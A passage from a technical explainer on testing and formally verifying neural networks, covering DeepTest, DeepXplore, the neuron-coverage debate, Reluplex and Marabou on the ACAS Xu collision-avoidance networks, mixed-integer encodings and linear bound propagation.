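Tian and colleagues assume that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar coverage. As evidence, they report a rank correlation between coverage and steering angle of 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With so many images, all three are statistically significant, but the last two are close to zero. Even for Epoch, the correlation is between coverage and how far the car steers, not whether it steers wrongly.

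### Judging an image that nobody has labelled

To recognise errors, DeepTest uses metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between a program's outputs on related inputs when nobody knows the right output for each. A driver should steer almost the same way on a given stretch of road in sunshine and in rain. The strictest version of this relation would require the network to give exactly the same angle for both images, and it would flag many harmless differences, since a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues instead require

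(θ_human − θ_changed)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ_human is the recorded human steering angle for the original image, θ_changed is the network's angle for the changed image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester sets the tolerance λ.

The formula compares the network's steering angle on the altered image with the human driver's angle, rather than with the network's own angle on the original image. A network that steers equally badly in sunshine and rain therefore fails the check, although the rain made no difference. Another network could pass even if the rain made its angle swing from one side of the human driver's to the other.

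The steering error that DeepTest tolerates depends on λ. The three networks output angles on a scale where 1 stands for the maximum of 25 degrees, and Chauffeur's MSE is 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, a λ of 1 allows the network to be off by about 6 degrees and a λ of 5 by nearly 14. The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error, so DeepTest allows larger errors from less accurate networks.

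Some changes to a camera image also change the correct steering angle. If the image is rotated by 30 degrees, nobody can tell the correct angle without looking at the scene. DeepTest therefore applies a filter to the simple changes, but not to rain, fog or the guided search. It counts failures only at settings where the network's MSE over all the changed images stays within ε of its MSE on the originals. The filter removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real faults. If a certain amount of blur made a network steer wrongly on most roads, its MSE would rise sharply and the filter would discard that setting.

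With ε at 0.03, the number of reported errors across the three networks falls as the tolerance grows:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

A small λ produces many false alarms and a large one misses faults. The table doesn't show which value is right, because that depends on how large a steering error must be to be dangerous, which varies with the road and the speed.

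### The errors DeepTest found

For their main results, Tian and colleagues chose a λ of 5 and an ε of 0.03. They applied seven types of simple change, each at ten strengths, to 1,000 road images, which gave them 70,000 synthetic images. Together with the rain, fog and guided-search images, these produced 6,339 reported errors.

The total does not measure how many defects the networks have. A single network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the errors (65%) in fog alone. Chauffeur had 201 errors in fog but 650 in rain, where Rambo had only 27. Rambo's errors in fog may well have one cause. Pei and colleagues warn that in image tests generally, a tester who has one failing image can produce as many more as they want by altering it slightly.

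Tian and colleagues reviewed the reported errors themselves and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was higher for the simple changes, at 8% (27 of 330). They call the check subjective and approximate. They give no figure for missed faults, which would have required checking the images that passed.

DeepTest also tried to repair one network, Epoch, by adding synthetic rain and fog to a set of road images and retraining the network on its original training data plus a random 66% of the new images. When tested on the rest, Epoch's MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On unaltered images it fell from 0.10 to 0.09. So training on synthetic bad weather helps with synthetic bad weather of the same kind, without making the network less accurate in clear conditions. Because the retraining images were chosen at random, the result is not evidence about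 the value of coverage.

### What follows from a failure, and from a pass

One confirmed failure, such as a network steering off the road in a foggy image, disproves the claim that the network steers correctly in all fog of that kind, however many other tests it passes. Like a successful attack, the failure puts an upper bound on robustness. The only possible objection is that the test was unfair, because the image was unrealistic or the correct steering angle really had changed.

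Passing every test, like surviving an attack, proves nothing about images that were not tested. Tian and colleagues write that their techniques "do not provide any theoretical guarantees", but they also point out that verifiers at the time could not handle networks of realistic size.

Testing proves a network safe only when it covers every case, which is rarely possible. Brightness is an exception. Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are at most 511 whole-number brightness shifts, and a computer can run a network on all of them in seconds. If the network is right each time, it is safe for that image under that one change. Testing every combination of four independent changes with 500 settings each would take about 60 billion runs per image. Rotation angles are continuous, so no list of tests can cover them all, although some certificates for rotation rely on random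 sampling.

### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

DeepXplore, the tool for which Pei and colleagues invented neuron coverage, avoids the need for labels in another way. It runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree, a method software testers call differential testing. If one network steers left and two steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

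DeepXplore starts from an input that all the networks place in the same class c. It picks one network j at random, and a neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then adjusts the input x, following the gradient, to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 × (network j's score for c) + λ2 × (output of neuron n).

The first two terms push network j away from the others and the third raises coverage. (These λs are weights, unrelated to DeepTest's tolerance.) Pei and colleagues allow only plausible changes, such as different lighting or small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each of 15 networks, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. In one of them, slightly darkening a road image made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

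The method needs at least two networks for the same task, and it cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. DeepTest avoids both limits, but it needs a relation that holds between the original and changed images.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Pei and colleagues argue that different neurons respond to different features, so a test set that activates more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. In a handwritten-digit network, two images of the same digit activated roughly 84 neurons each and shared about 74, while images of different digits shared about 46. They also retrained three digit networks with 100 of DeepXplore's inputs and gained 1 to 3 percentage points more accuracy than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that early work linked higher coverage to a better chance of detecting wrong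 classifications.

However, when Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digits with and without the coverage term, the term raised coverage by little more than a percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found in all three trials, for example from 871 to 776. They accept this loss because the inputs became more diverse. But they measure diversity by the inputs' distance from their starting images, and inputs that are far from those images can still all reveal the same fault.

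Full coverage is also easy to reach. DeepXplore reached 100% on digit networks from 9 starting images in under 8 seconds, and on ImageNet networks from 35 images in about 45 seconds. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, which are hard to activate. Because so few images are enough, coverage does little to distinguish a good test set from a poor one.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage is correlated with robustness in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each network separately on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They compared coverage with robustness, which they measured by the CLEVER score and by a Lipschitz constant computed from the weights.

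Neuron coverage had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness score, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks, and a value of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage has the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs. The correlation is weak, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if high coverage indicated robustness.

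This result warrants caution because CLEVER only estimates robustness and can be badly wrong. Some of the correlations also changed with the data set or the type of network. And because every network was tested on the same standard images, the result only compares networks. It doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage is better for a given network, which is what a tester wants to know.

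Dong and colleagues come closer to that question in a second analysis. They measured how much the adversarial examples raised each network's coverage and how much retraining on such examples improved its robustness. They found no correlation between the two for any coverage criterion, except a negative one for a single criterion on CIFAR-10.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of coverage better. They used DeepHunter, which randomly changes images much as DeepTest does, to collect images that the network got wrong. They then retrained networks either on those that raised coverage or on those that did not. The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly on eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Coverage may still help, but any benefit was too small for the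 experiment to detect.

Yang and colleagues also found that gradient attacks, such as projected gradient descent, cause significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter. This is unsurprising because these attacks change the input specifically to cause a misclassification, while DeepHunter makes random changes and checks coverage. Yang and colleagues describe a more telling experiment from 2020, in which Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage term to projected gradient descent and found that this made it worse at finding adversarial examples.

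In a third test, *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) altered images given to YOLOv3, a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They collected the altered images on which its performance dropped sharply and retrained the network on them. For some of the retrained networks, they kept an altered image only if it also raised neuron coverage.

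Retraining greatly improved the networks' results on adversarial images, but the coverage requirement added no further benefit. Networks retrained on natural changes, such as different brightness or sharpness, improved by an average of 60% with the requirement and 63% without it. Networks retrained on adversarial examples improved by an average of 64% with it and 67% without it. These small gaps are not evidence that coverage does harm, because each average without coverage comes from only two networks, and individual results with coverage ranged from 51% to 66% among the networks retrained on natural changes.

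These experiments undermine coverage as a guide, but not DeepTest's use of realistic changes. Yang and colleagues found that networks retrained against gradient attacks did worse on DeepHunter's images than they had before retraining (p = 0.024). This held even when they limited DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, such as noise and brightness, excluding rotation and blurring. So a tool of this kind finds failures that training against the usual attacks does not repair. The altered images may explain this result, rather than the coverage rule, since the experiment does not separate the two.

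### Finer criteria and other measures

One response to the criticism is to measure coverage in more detail. K-multisection coverage records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into k equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts neurons that the tests push outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports these and several other criteria.

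More detail doesn't remove the basic weakness, as the example network shows. If both of its neurons had outputs between 0 and 1 during training, a tester can divide that range into ten sections and test the inputs (0.05, 0), (0.15, 0) and so on up to (0.95, 0). At each input the two neurons have equal outputs, so the ten inputs reach every section of both neurons. But score A is always 0.1 ahead, so the network answers A every time. The answer changes to B only where the second neuron's output exceeds the first's by more than 0.1, and a criterion that measures each neuron separately doesn't measure that difference, however many sections it uses.

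Other criteria consider neurons together. Sign-sign coverage, which *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes, concerns whether a change in one neuron's sign changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *NPC* (2022) states that the relationship between the older criteria and a network's decisions is unknown, and proposes covering paths of neurons that reflect the network's decision logic. The paper adds that a coarse criterion of this kind misses some of the logic, while a fine one needs a huge number of inputs.

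*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) measures how far a network's activations on a test input differ from those on its training data, on the premise that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Dong and colleagues included two versions of this measure in their study, and neither correlated positively with robustness.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that better coverage criteria are unlikely to help. High coverage means that the tests exercise the features the network learned in training. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no neurons that respond to snow, and a test set without snow can still reach full coverage. The test set then has the same gap as the training set, and the coverage figure does not show it.

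Work on coverage has nevertheless continued. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a newer layer-by-layer criterion and includes experiments. Both also cite research on mutation testing, which judges tests by whether they detect deliberately planted faults. In the example network, a planted fault could change the constant in score A from 0.1 to −0.1. The answer would still be A at (0, 1) but would change to B at (1, 0), so of these two inputs, only (1, 0) would reveal the fault. A test at (1, 0) would still miss the original network's adversarial example at (1, −0.1).

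## How does Reluplex prove or refute a property exactly?

Reluplex treats every value inside the network as an unknown in a system of equations and inequalities, which lets it search the whole region around an input at once. Testing many points in that region could still miss one that fails.

### From a property to a search

To prove a property, the user asks the solver to find a violation. Suppose the example network should answer A everywhere within distance 1.1 of (0, 1). The user asks for a point in that square where score B is at least as high as score A. If no such point exists, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

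Katz and colleagues give each neuron two variables, one for the value that enters the ReLU and one for the value that leaves it. For the example network the query consists of three equations,

in1 = x1 + x2

in2 = x1 − x2

gap = out2 − out1,

the bounds

−1.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1, −0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 2.1, out1 ≥ 0, out2 ≥ 0, gap ≥ 0.1,

and one ReLU constraint per neuron, out1 = ReLU(in1) and out2 = ReLU(in2). The bound on the gap describes the failure. Score B is out2 and score A is out1 + 0.1, so B ties or wins exactly when the gap is at least 0.1.

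Larger networks only require more of the same steps. If there are several rival classes, the user can run a separate query for each in parallel. The method accepts any region that linear constraints can describe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that this includes regions defined by the l1 and l-infinity norms. An l2 region has a curved edge, so linear constraints cannot describe it.

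### The simplex method

Without the two ReLU constraints, the query would be a linear problem that the simplex method could solve. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a list of equations, each with one variable alone on the left. The solver can set the variables on the right directly, and it computes those on the left from them.

If a variable on the right is outside its bounds, the solver moves it inside, which is called an update. If a variable on the left is outside its bounds, the solver first rearranges the equation to swap that variable with one on the right, which is called a pivot. For instance, in2 = x1 − x2 becomes x1 = in2 + x2, so the solver can set in2 directly and compute x1 from the equation. The solver also substitutes the new expression for x1 wherever x1 appears in the other equations.

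Correcting one variable may push another out of bounds, so the process repeats. If every variable ends up within its bounds, their values are a solution. If some variable on the left has to move and no variable on the right has room to move it in the required direction, there is no solution.

### Repairing one neuron at a time

Reluplex (the name joins "ReLU" and "simplex") at first lets a neuron's two variables disagree, just as simplex lets variables stay out of bounds for a while. Once all the bounds hold, it picks a neuron whose output does not match its input and repairs it, by changing either the input or the output. One possible run on the query above starts with every variable at zero:

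| Step | x1 | x2 | in1 | out1 | in2 | out2 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the gap is below 0.1 |
| Raise the gap to 0.1 by raising out2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | neuron 2 |
| Raise in2 to 0.1 by raising x1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | neuron 1 |
| Lower in1 to 0, keeping in2 at 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | nothing |

The last step needs a pivot that puts both inputs on the left, giving x1 = (in1 + in2)/2 and x2 = (in1 − in2)/2. The result is the point (0.05, −0.05), where both scores are 0.1. The property is false at radius 1.1, and the solver found this without checking the two neurons' modes case by case.

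A different choice in the last step would have led to repeated repairs. If the solver repairs neuron 1 by raising out1 to 0.1, out2 has to rise to 0.2 to maintain the gap, which makes neuron 2 wrong again. Raising x1 to 0.2 to repair neuron 2 makes neuron 1 wrong again, and the pattern continues in steps of 0.1.

To avoid repeating these repairs for long, Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the neuron when the count reaches a limit, which Katz and colleagues set at five. A split replaces the problem with two, and the neuron is linear in each. In one, the neuron's input is at most zero and its output is zero. In the other, its input is at least zero and its output equals its input.

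### The example network at radius 0.6

At radius 0.6, x1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.4 and 1.6. Going through all four combinations of modes showed that the smallest margin here is 0.1. Splitting only the second neuron is enough to prove the network safe:

- If x1 − x2 is at most 0, score B is 0. Score A is never below 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.1.
- Otherwise x1 is at least x2, which is at least 0.4. Both neurons are then active, and the margin is (x1 + x2 + 0.1) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.9.

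Neither case allows a margin of zero or less, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is safe. Reluplex returns only yes or no. To find the smallest margin, the user would ask whether the margin can fall to a value c, then repeat the query with other values of c.

Reluplex can settle this query without splitting because it also derives new bounds from the equations. The gap must be at least 0.1 and out1 is never negative, so out2 is at least 0.1. A positive output means that neuron 2 is active, so in2 is also at least 0.1. Then x1 = in2 + x2 is at least 0.5 and in1 = x1 + x2 is at least 0.9, which makes neuron 1 active too. This means out1 is at least 0.9, so out2 must be at least 1.0 to keep the gap. But out2 equals x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 0.2. The lower bound on out2 is now above its upper bound, so the query has no solution.

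Because the derivation used the failure condition as well as the input region, it could fix the mode of neurons that are unstable over the region. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the solver to fix all the others this way. When bounds contradict each other after several nested splits, Reluplex also identifies which split caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight, the solver can undo the last three at once instead of trying their alternatives one by one.

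### The exact safe radius

The example network is safe at radius 1 and has an adversarial example at distance 1.1. Case analysis settles what happens between these distances. Score A is at least 0.1 everywhere, so B can tie or win only where neuron 2 is active. If neuron 1 is also active, the margin is 2·x2 + 0.1, which is zero or less only if x2 ≤ −0.05. If neuron 1 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and B ties or wins only if x1 − x2 ≥ 0.1. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 2·x2 ≤ −0.1, so x2 ≤ −0.05 in this case too.

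Every unsafe point is therefore at least 1.05 from (0, 1). The tie that Reluplex reached above, at (0.05, −0.05), is exactly 1.05 away, so the network is safe at every radius below 1.05 and unsafe at 1.05 and above.

For a real network, the user replaces this hand algebra with a binary search. They run Reluplex at the radius halfway between the largest one proved safe and the smallest one found unsafe, then repeat on the narrower interval. Starting from a safe radius of 1 and an unsafe radius of 1.1, seven queries would narrow the interval to less than 0.001.

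### Why both answers are correct

A "satisfiable" answer is easier to justify than an "unsatisfiable" one. Pivots only rearrange the equations, updates change values while keeping the equations true, and bounds only get tighter. So when the solver stops with every bound and ReLU constraint satisfied, it has found an input in the region the user specified, along with the values the network would compute on that input.

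Reluplex returns "unsatisfiable" only when every branch of its search has failed, which proves that no counterexample exists, even among inputs the solver never visited. If there were a counterexample, no step of the search could eliminate it. Repairs change only the solver's current values, and each new bound follows from constraints that the counterexample satisfies. Every neuron's input is either at most zero or at least zero, so a split keeps the counterexample in at least one branch. Simplex cannot report that a branch containing the counterexample has no solution, so at least one branch would survive.

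To prove that Reluplex is complete, it is enough to show that some order of steps always finishes. The solver could split every neuron at the start and run simplex on each resulting linear problem, using a known pivot rule that prevents cycling. This enumerates every case, up to 2^300 for one aircraft network. Limiting the number of repairs per neuron also guarantees that the solver finishes, usually much sooner. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its numbers for speed.

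### Ten properties of an aircraft system

The aircraft networks were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose prototype used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified avionics hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

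The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and heading towards the aircraft, with both flying at more than 950 feet per second. Under these conditions, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so to look for a violation, the solver adds four inequalities that make the score for "clear of conflict" the lowest of the five.

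| | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
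| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
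| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder, different network from 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The runs that finished took about ten days in total.

A refutation can reveal a fault in either the specification or the network. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the specification. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the network was to be retrained.

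Run times depend heavily on the size of the region. Property 4 took about five minutes per network. Property 7, which the solver did not solve, covers every angle and heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet. The solver never nested more than 69 splits on average, out of 300 ReLUs, but the number of branches was still large, with Property 1 taking about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks.

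General-purpose solvers did much worse. Katz and colleagues gave eight simpler queries on two of the networks to four logic solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and integer optimisation, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the logic solvers answered none of the queries, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the tools find violations and gives little evidence of how well they prove that there are none.

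### Robustness around single points

In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues checked ordinary l-infinity robustness for one of the networks at five arbitrary points. For one point, the solver found adversarial examples at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved safety at 0.025, so the exact safe radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Another point was safe at every radius they tried, but the time needed to prove it rose steeply:

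| Radius | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof more than 2,000 times slower, since more neurons are unstable in a wider region.

Near the boundary between two advisories, a tiny change in the input may rightly change the answer. In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues therefore tested a requirement that makes sense at any point: no score may change by ε or more within a radius of 0.018. They varied ε. At one point, Reluplex found a violation for ε = 0.01 in 5 seconds and one for ε = 0.02 in about two hours, but needed more than ten hours to prove that there was none for ε = 0.03. At the four other points, no query took longer than 25 minutes. The hard queries were those with ε close to the smallest value for which the requirement holds, where violations are rare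 or only just impossible.

Global robustness requires any two inputs that are close to each other to get similar scores. Checking it means encoding two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The inputs also range over a large domain, in which few ReLUs are always active or always inactive. Reluplex could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

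The aircraft networks are still a standard test case. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example in the documentation for the company's 2026 software release, proves the networks' local robustness as one step in verifying and deploying them.

### Marabou

Reluplex was a proof of concept, and its successor, Marabou, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much Marabou has changed since then. It still uses linear constraints, a search, and splits where necessary, but at each stage of the search it now uses a method called DeepSoI by default instead of Reluplex's repairs.

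DeepSoI adds up how much each neuron violates its ReLU constraint and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the run above, the total after the first step would be 0.1, from neuron 2 alone. Considering all the neurons together makes it less likely that repairing one will keep breaking another. If a solution exists, the method provably converges to one, and Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the old repairs in practice. When Marabou splits a neuron, it chooses the one that affects the total most.

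Marabou also computes bounds layer by layer each time the search reaches a new stage. It can divide a query among several processors or write out a proof for another program to check. Of 745 queries from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. The comparison did not include Reluplex.

Marabou 2.0 also handles a wider range of networks. It supports more than ten kinds of non-linear function, including the maximum, which many image networks use, and the rounding steps in networks that run on small chips. For smooth curves such as the sigmoid, it uses linear approximations and refines them where they are too coarse. Its completeness guarantee covers only functions made of straight pieces.

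Users have applied Marabou to questions beyond robustness in a ball around a point. To check whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, they joined several copies of its control network, one per time step, and asked whether the robot could return to an earlier state and so repeat itself forever. Marabou found such loops where gradient-based searches had found none, and some of them also occurred on the real robot. To check robustness to changes in the weather, they connected an image classifier to a second network that generates altered images, and asked whether any image the generator can produce changes the classifier's answer. A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce, whereas DeepTest could only sample rain and fog, but the generator may not reproduce all real weather.

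### Reluplex for convolutional networks

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small table of weights across the picture, and pooling layers, which keep, for example, only the largest value in each small window. They end with fully connected layers, like those in the aircraft networks. *Conv-Reluplex* applies Reluplex only to these fully connected layers. The program runs an image through the early layers, allows every resulting feature to change by up to δ, and uses Reluplex to check whether the final layers can give a wrong answer. If they can, it searches backwards through pooling and convolution for an image that would produce the altered features.

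For one handwritten 6, the final layers were safe at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 Reluplex found features that those layers classify as a 5. However, δ measures changes to features, while an attacker changes pixels. Certifying the image would require a bound on how far the features can move when the pixels change by a given amount, which the framework does not compute.

The counterexamples have a similar weakness. Some altered features do not correspond to any image, and the program discards them. When many images fit, it may pick the one with the highest or lowest total brightness, which need not be close to the original. The rule for undoing pooling can only lower values, so if a window holds 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the altered feature is 7, the window does not change and the feature remains 6.

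The paper also reports that retraining on such images raised accuracy on new images of the same kind from 0% to 99.65%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. This shows that the network can learn to recognise these images, but it is weaker evidence of general robustness. Retraining also changes the features, so a δ of 0.6 may not mean the same thing before and after.

Reluplex's mathematics does not require this detour. A convolution is a linear operation, and the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so Reluplex could encode the whole network starting from the pixels. The obstacle is the number of ReLUs, but another exact method has verified convolutional networks directly from the pixels.

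### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable ReLU with one variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output y has to satisfy

y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0.

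When a = 0, the last two inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the first two force y to equal z, and the last then requires z to be at least 0. These are the neuron's two modes, so the encoding is exact. Stable neurons don't need the variable a.

A solver for these programs first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program whose minimum is at most the true one. In the example network at radius 0.6, the second neuron's input lies between −2.2 and 0.2, and the relaxed minimum of the margin is about −0.017. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network is safe, so the solver fixes the second neuron's a at 0 and then at 1. The minimum margins in these two cases are 0.1 and 0.9, as before. Both are positive, so the network is safe at this radius. Faster verifiers use the same strategy,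 called branch and bound, with bounds that are faster to compute.

The values of l and u strongly affect how useful the relaxation is. If the encoding used −100 and 100 for the second neuron, it would still be exact, but the relaxed minimum would be about −49.5, which would give the solver hardly any guidance. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant of this kind when they encoded their queries for Gurobi, which may partly explain why the solver timed out so often.

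Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a convolutional network that classifies digits. With separate lower and upper bounds, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced the two bounds with −M and M, where M was the larger of the two in absolute value, it took 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing bounds for later layers, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. To save time, they start with interval arithmetic and use slower, tighter methods only for neurons whose mode it can't determine.

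On digit networks their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves. It was also fast enough to determine robust accuracy exactly for some networks, over all 10,000 MNIST test images. The following figures are for four networks of the same design, each trained for a different l-infinity radius. They give the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example:

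| Radius | Found by projected gradient descent | Exact share | Best earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The attack misses few adversarial examples at the smallest radius, but at a radius of 0.4 it misses them for almost a tenth of all images. The earlier bound understates robustness at that radius by even more.

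The largest network they verified has 107,496 ReLUs and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. At a radius of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassifies 73% of unaltered photographs, so an exact answer about it is of limited use.

Network size alone is a poor guide to how long exact verification takes. Two of the digit networks share a design with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to have provable bounds had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the one trained on adversarial examples had about 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network has only 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, yet the verifier left roughly one image in six undecided with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

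## How do faster verifiers compute a lower bound?

Faster verifiers find a positive lower bound on the margin by relaxation, replacing each unstable ReLU with looser constraints that are easier to compute with and that every real input still satisfies. The looser the constraints, the more safe inputs the verifier fails to certify.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the cheapest method, applies the interval arithmetic of the earlier examples layer by layer. Suppose the numbers entering a layer lie between l and u. Let W⁺ be the layer's weight table with the negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the table with the positive entries set to zero. The values before the ReLU then lie between

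W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight gives its lowest result at the lowest input and a negative weight at the highest. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. If no weight is negative, as *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) points out, the calculation amounts to evaluating the layer once at l and once at u.

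In the example network, the two neurons have inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and outputs y1 and y2. Within 0.6 of (0, 1), z1 lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and z2 between −2.2 and 0.2, which gives the earlier margin bound of −0.1. For a radius r a little above 0.5, the bound is 1.1 − 2r, so interval bounds can certify robustness only up to a radius of 0.55, although the true safe radius is 1.05.

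### Two lines around each neuron

Intervals don't capture that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs. Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the network's inputs instead of a pair of numbers. Fast-Lin (2018), CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) all work this way.

Weighted sums and stable ReLUs are already linear, so only unstable ReLUs need a relaxation. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, two straight lines enclose its output y:

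αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and is the lowest valid straight upper bound. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1 (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026). In the example, the second neuron's upper line is (z2 + 2.2)/12.

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces an output that raises the margin with its lower line, and one that reduces the margin with its upper line, so the result can only be lower than the true margin. In the example the margin is y1 + 0.1 − y2, which gives

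margin ≥ α(x1 + x2) + 0.1 − (x1 − x2 + 2.2)/12
= (α − 1/12)·x1 + (α + 1/12)·x2 − 1/12.

In a deeper network, the first replacement gives an expression in the previous layer's outputs. The verifier keeps replacing outputs, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs are left. Terms with the same input then combine or cancel. In the 20-layer network of sums and differences, where intervals overstated the variation by a factor of 1,024, every ReLU is stable, so this method gives the exact answer.

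Minimising a linear expression over an l-infinity region takes one line of arithmetic. The minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For an l2 region, the verifier replaces that sum with the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

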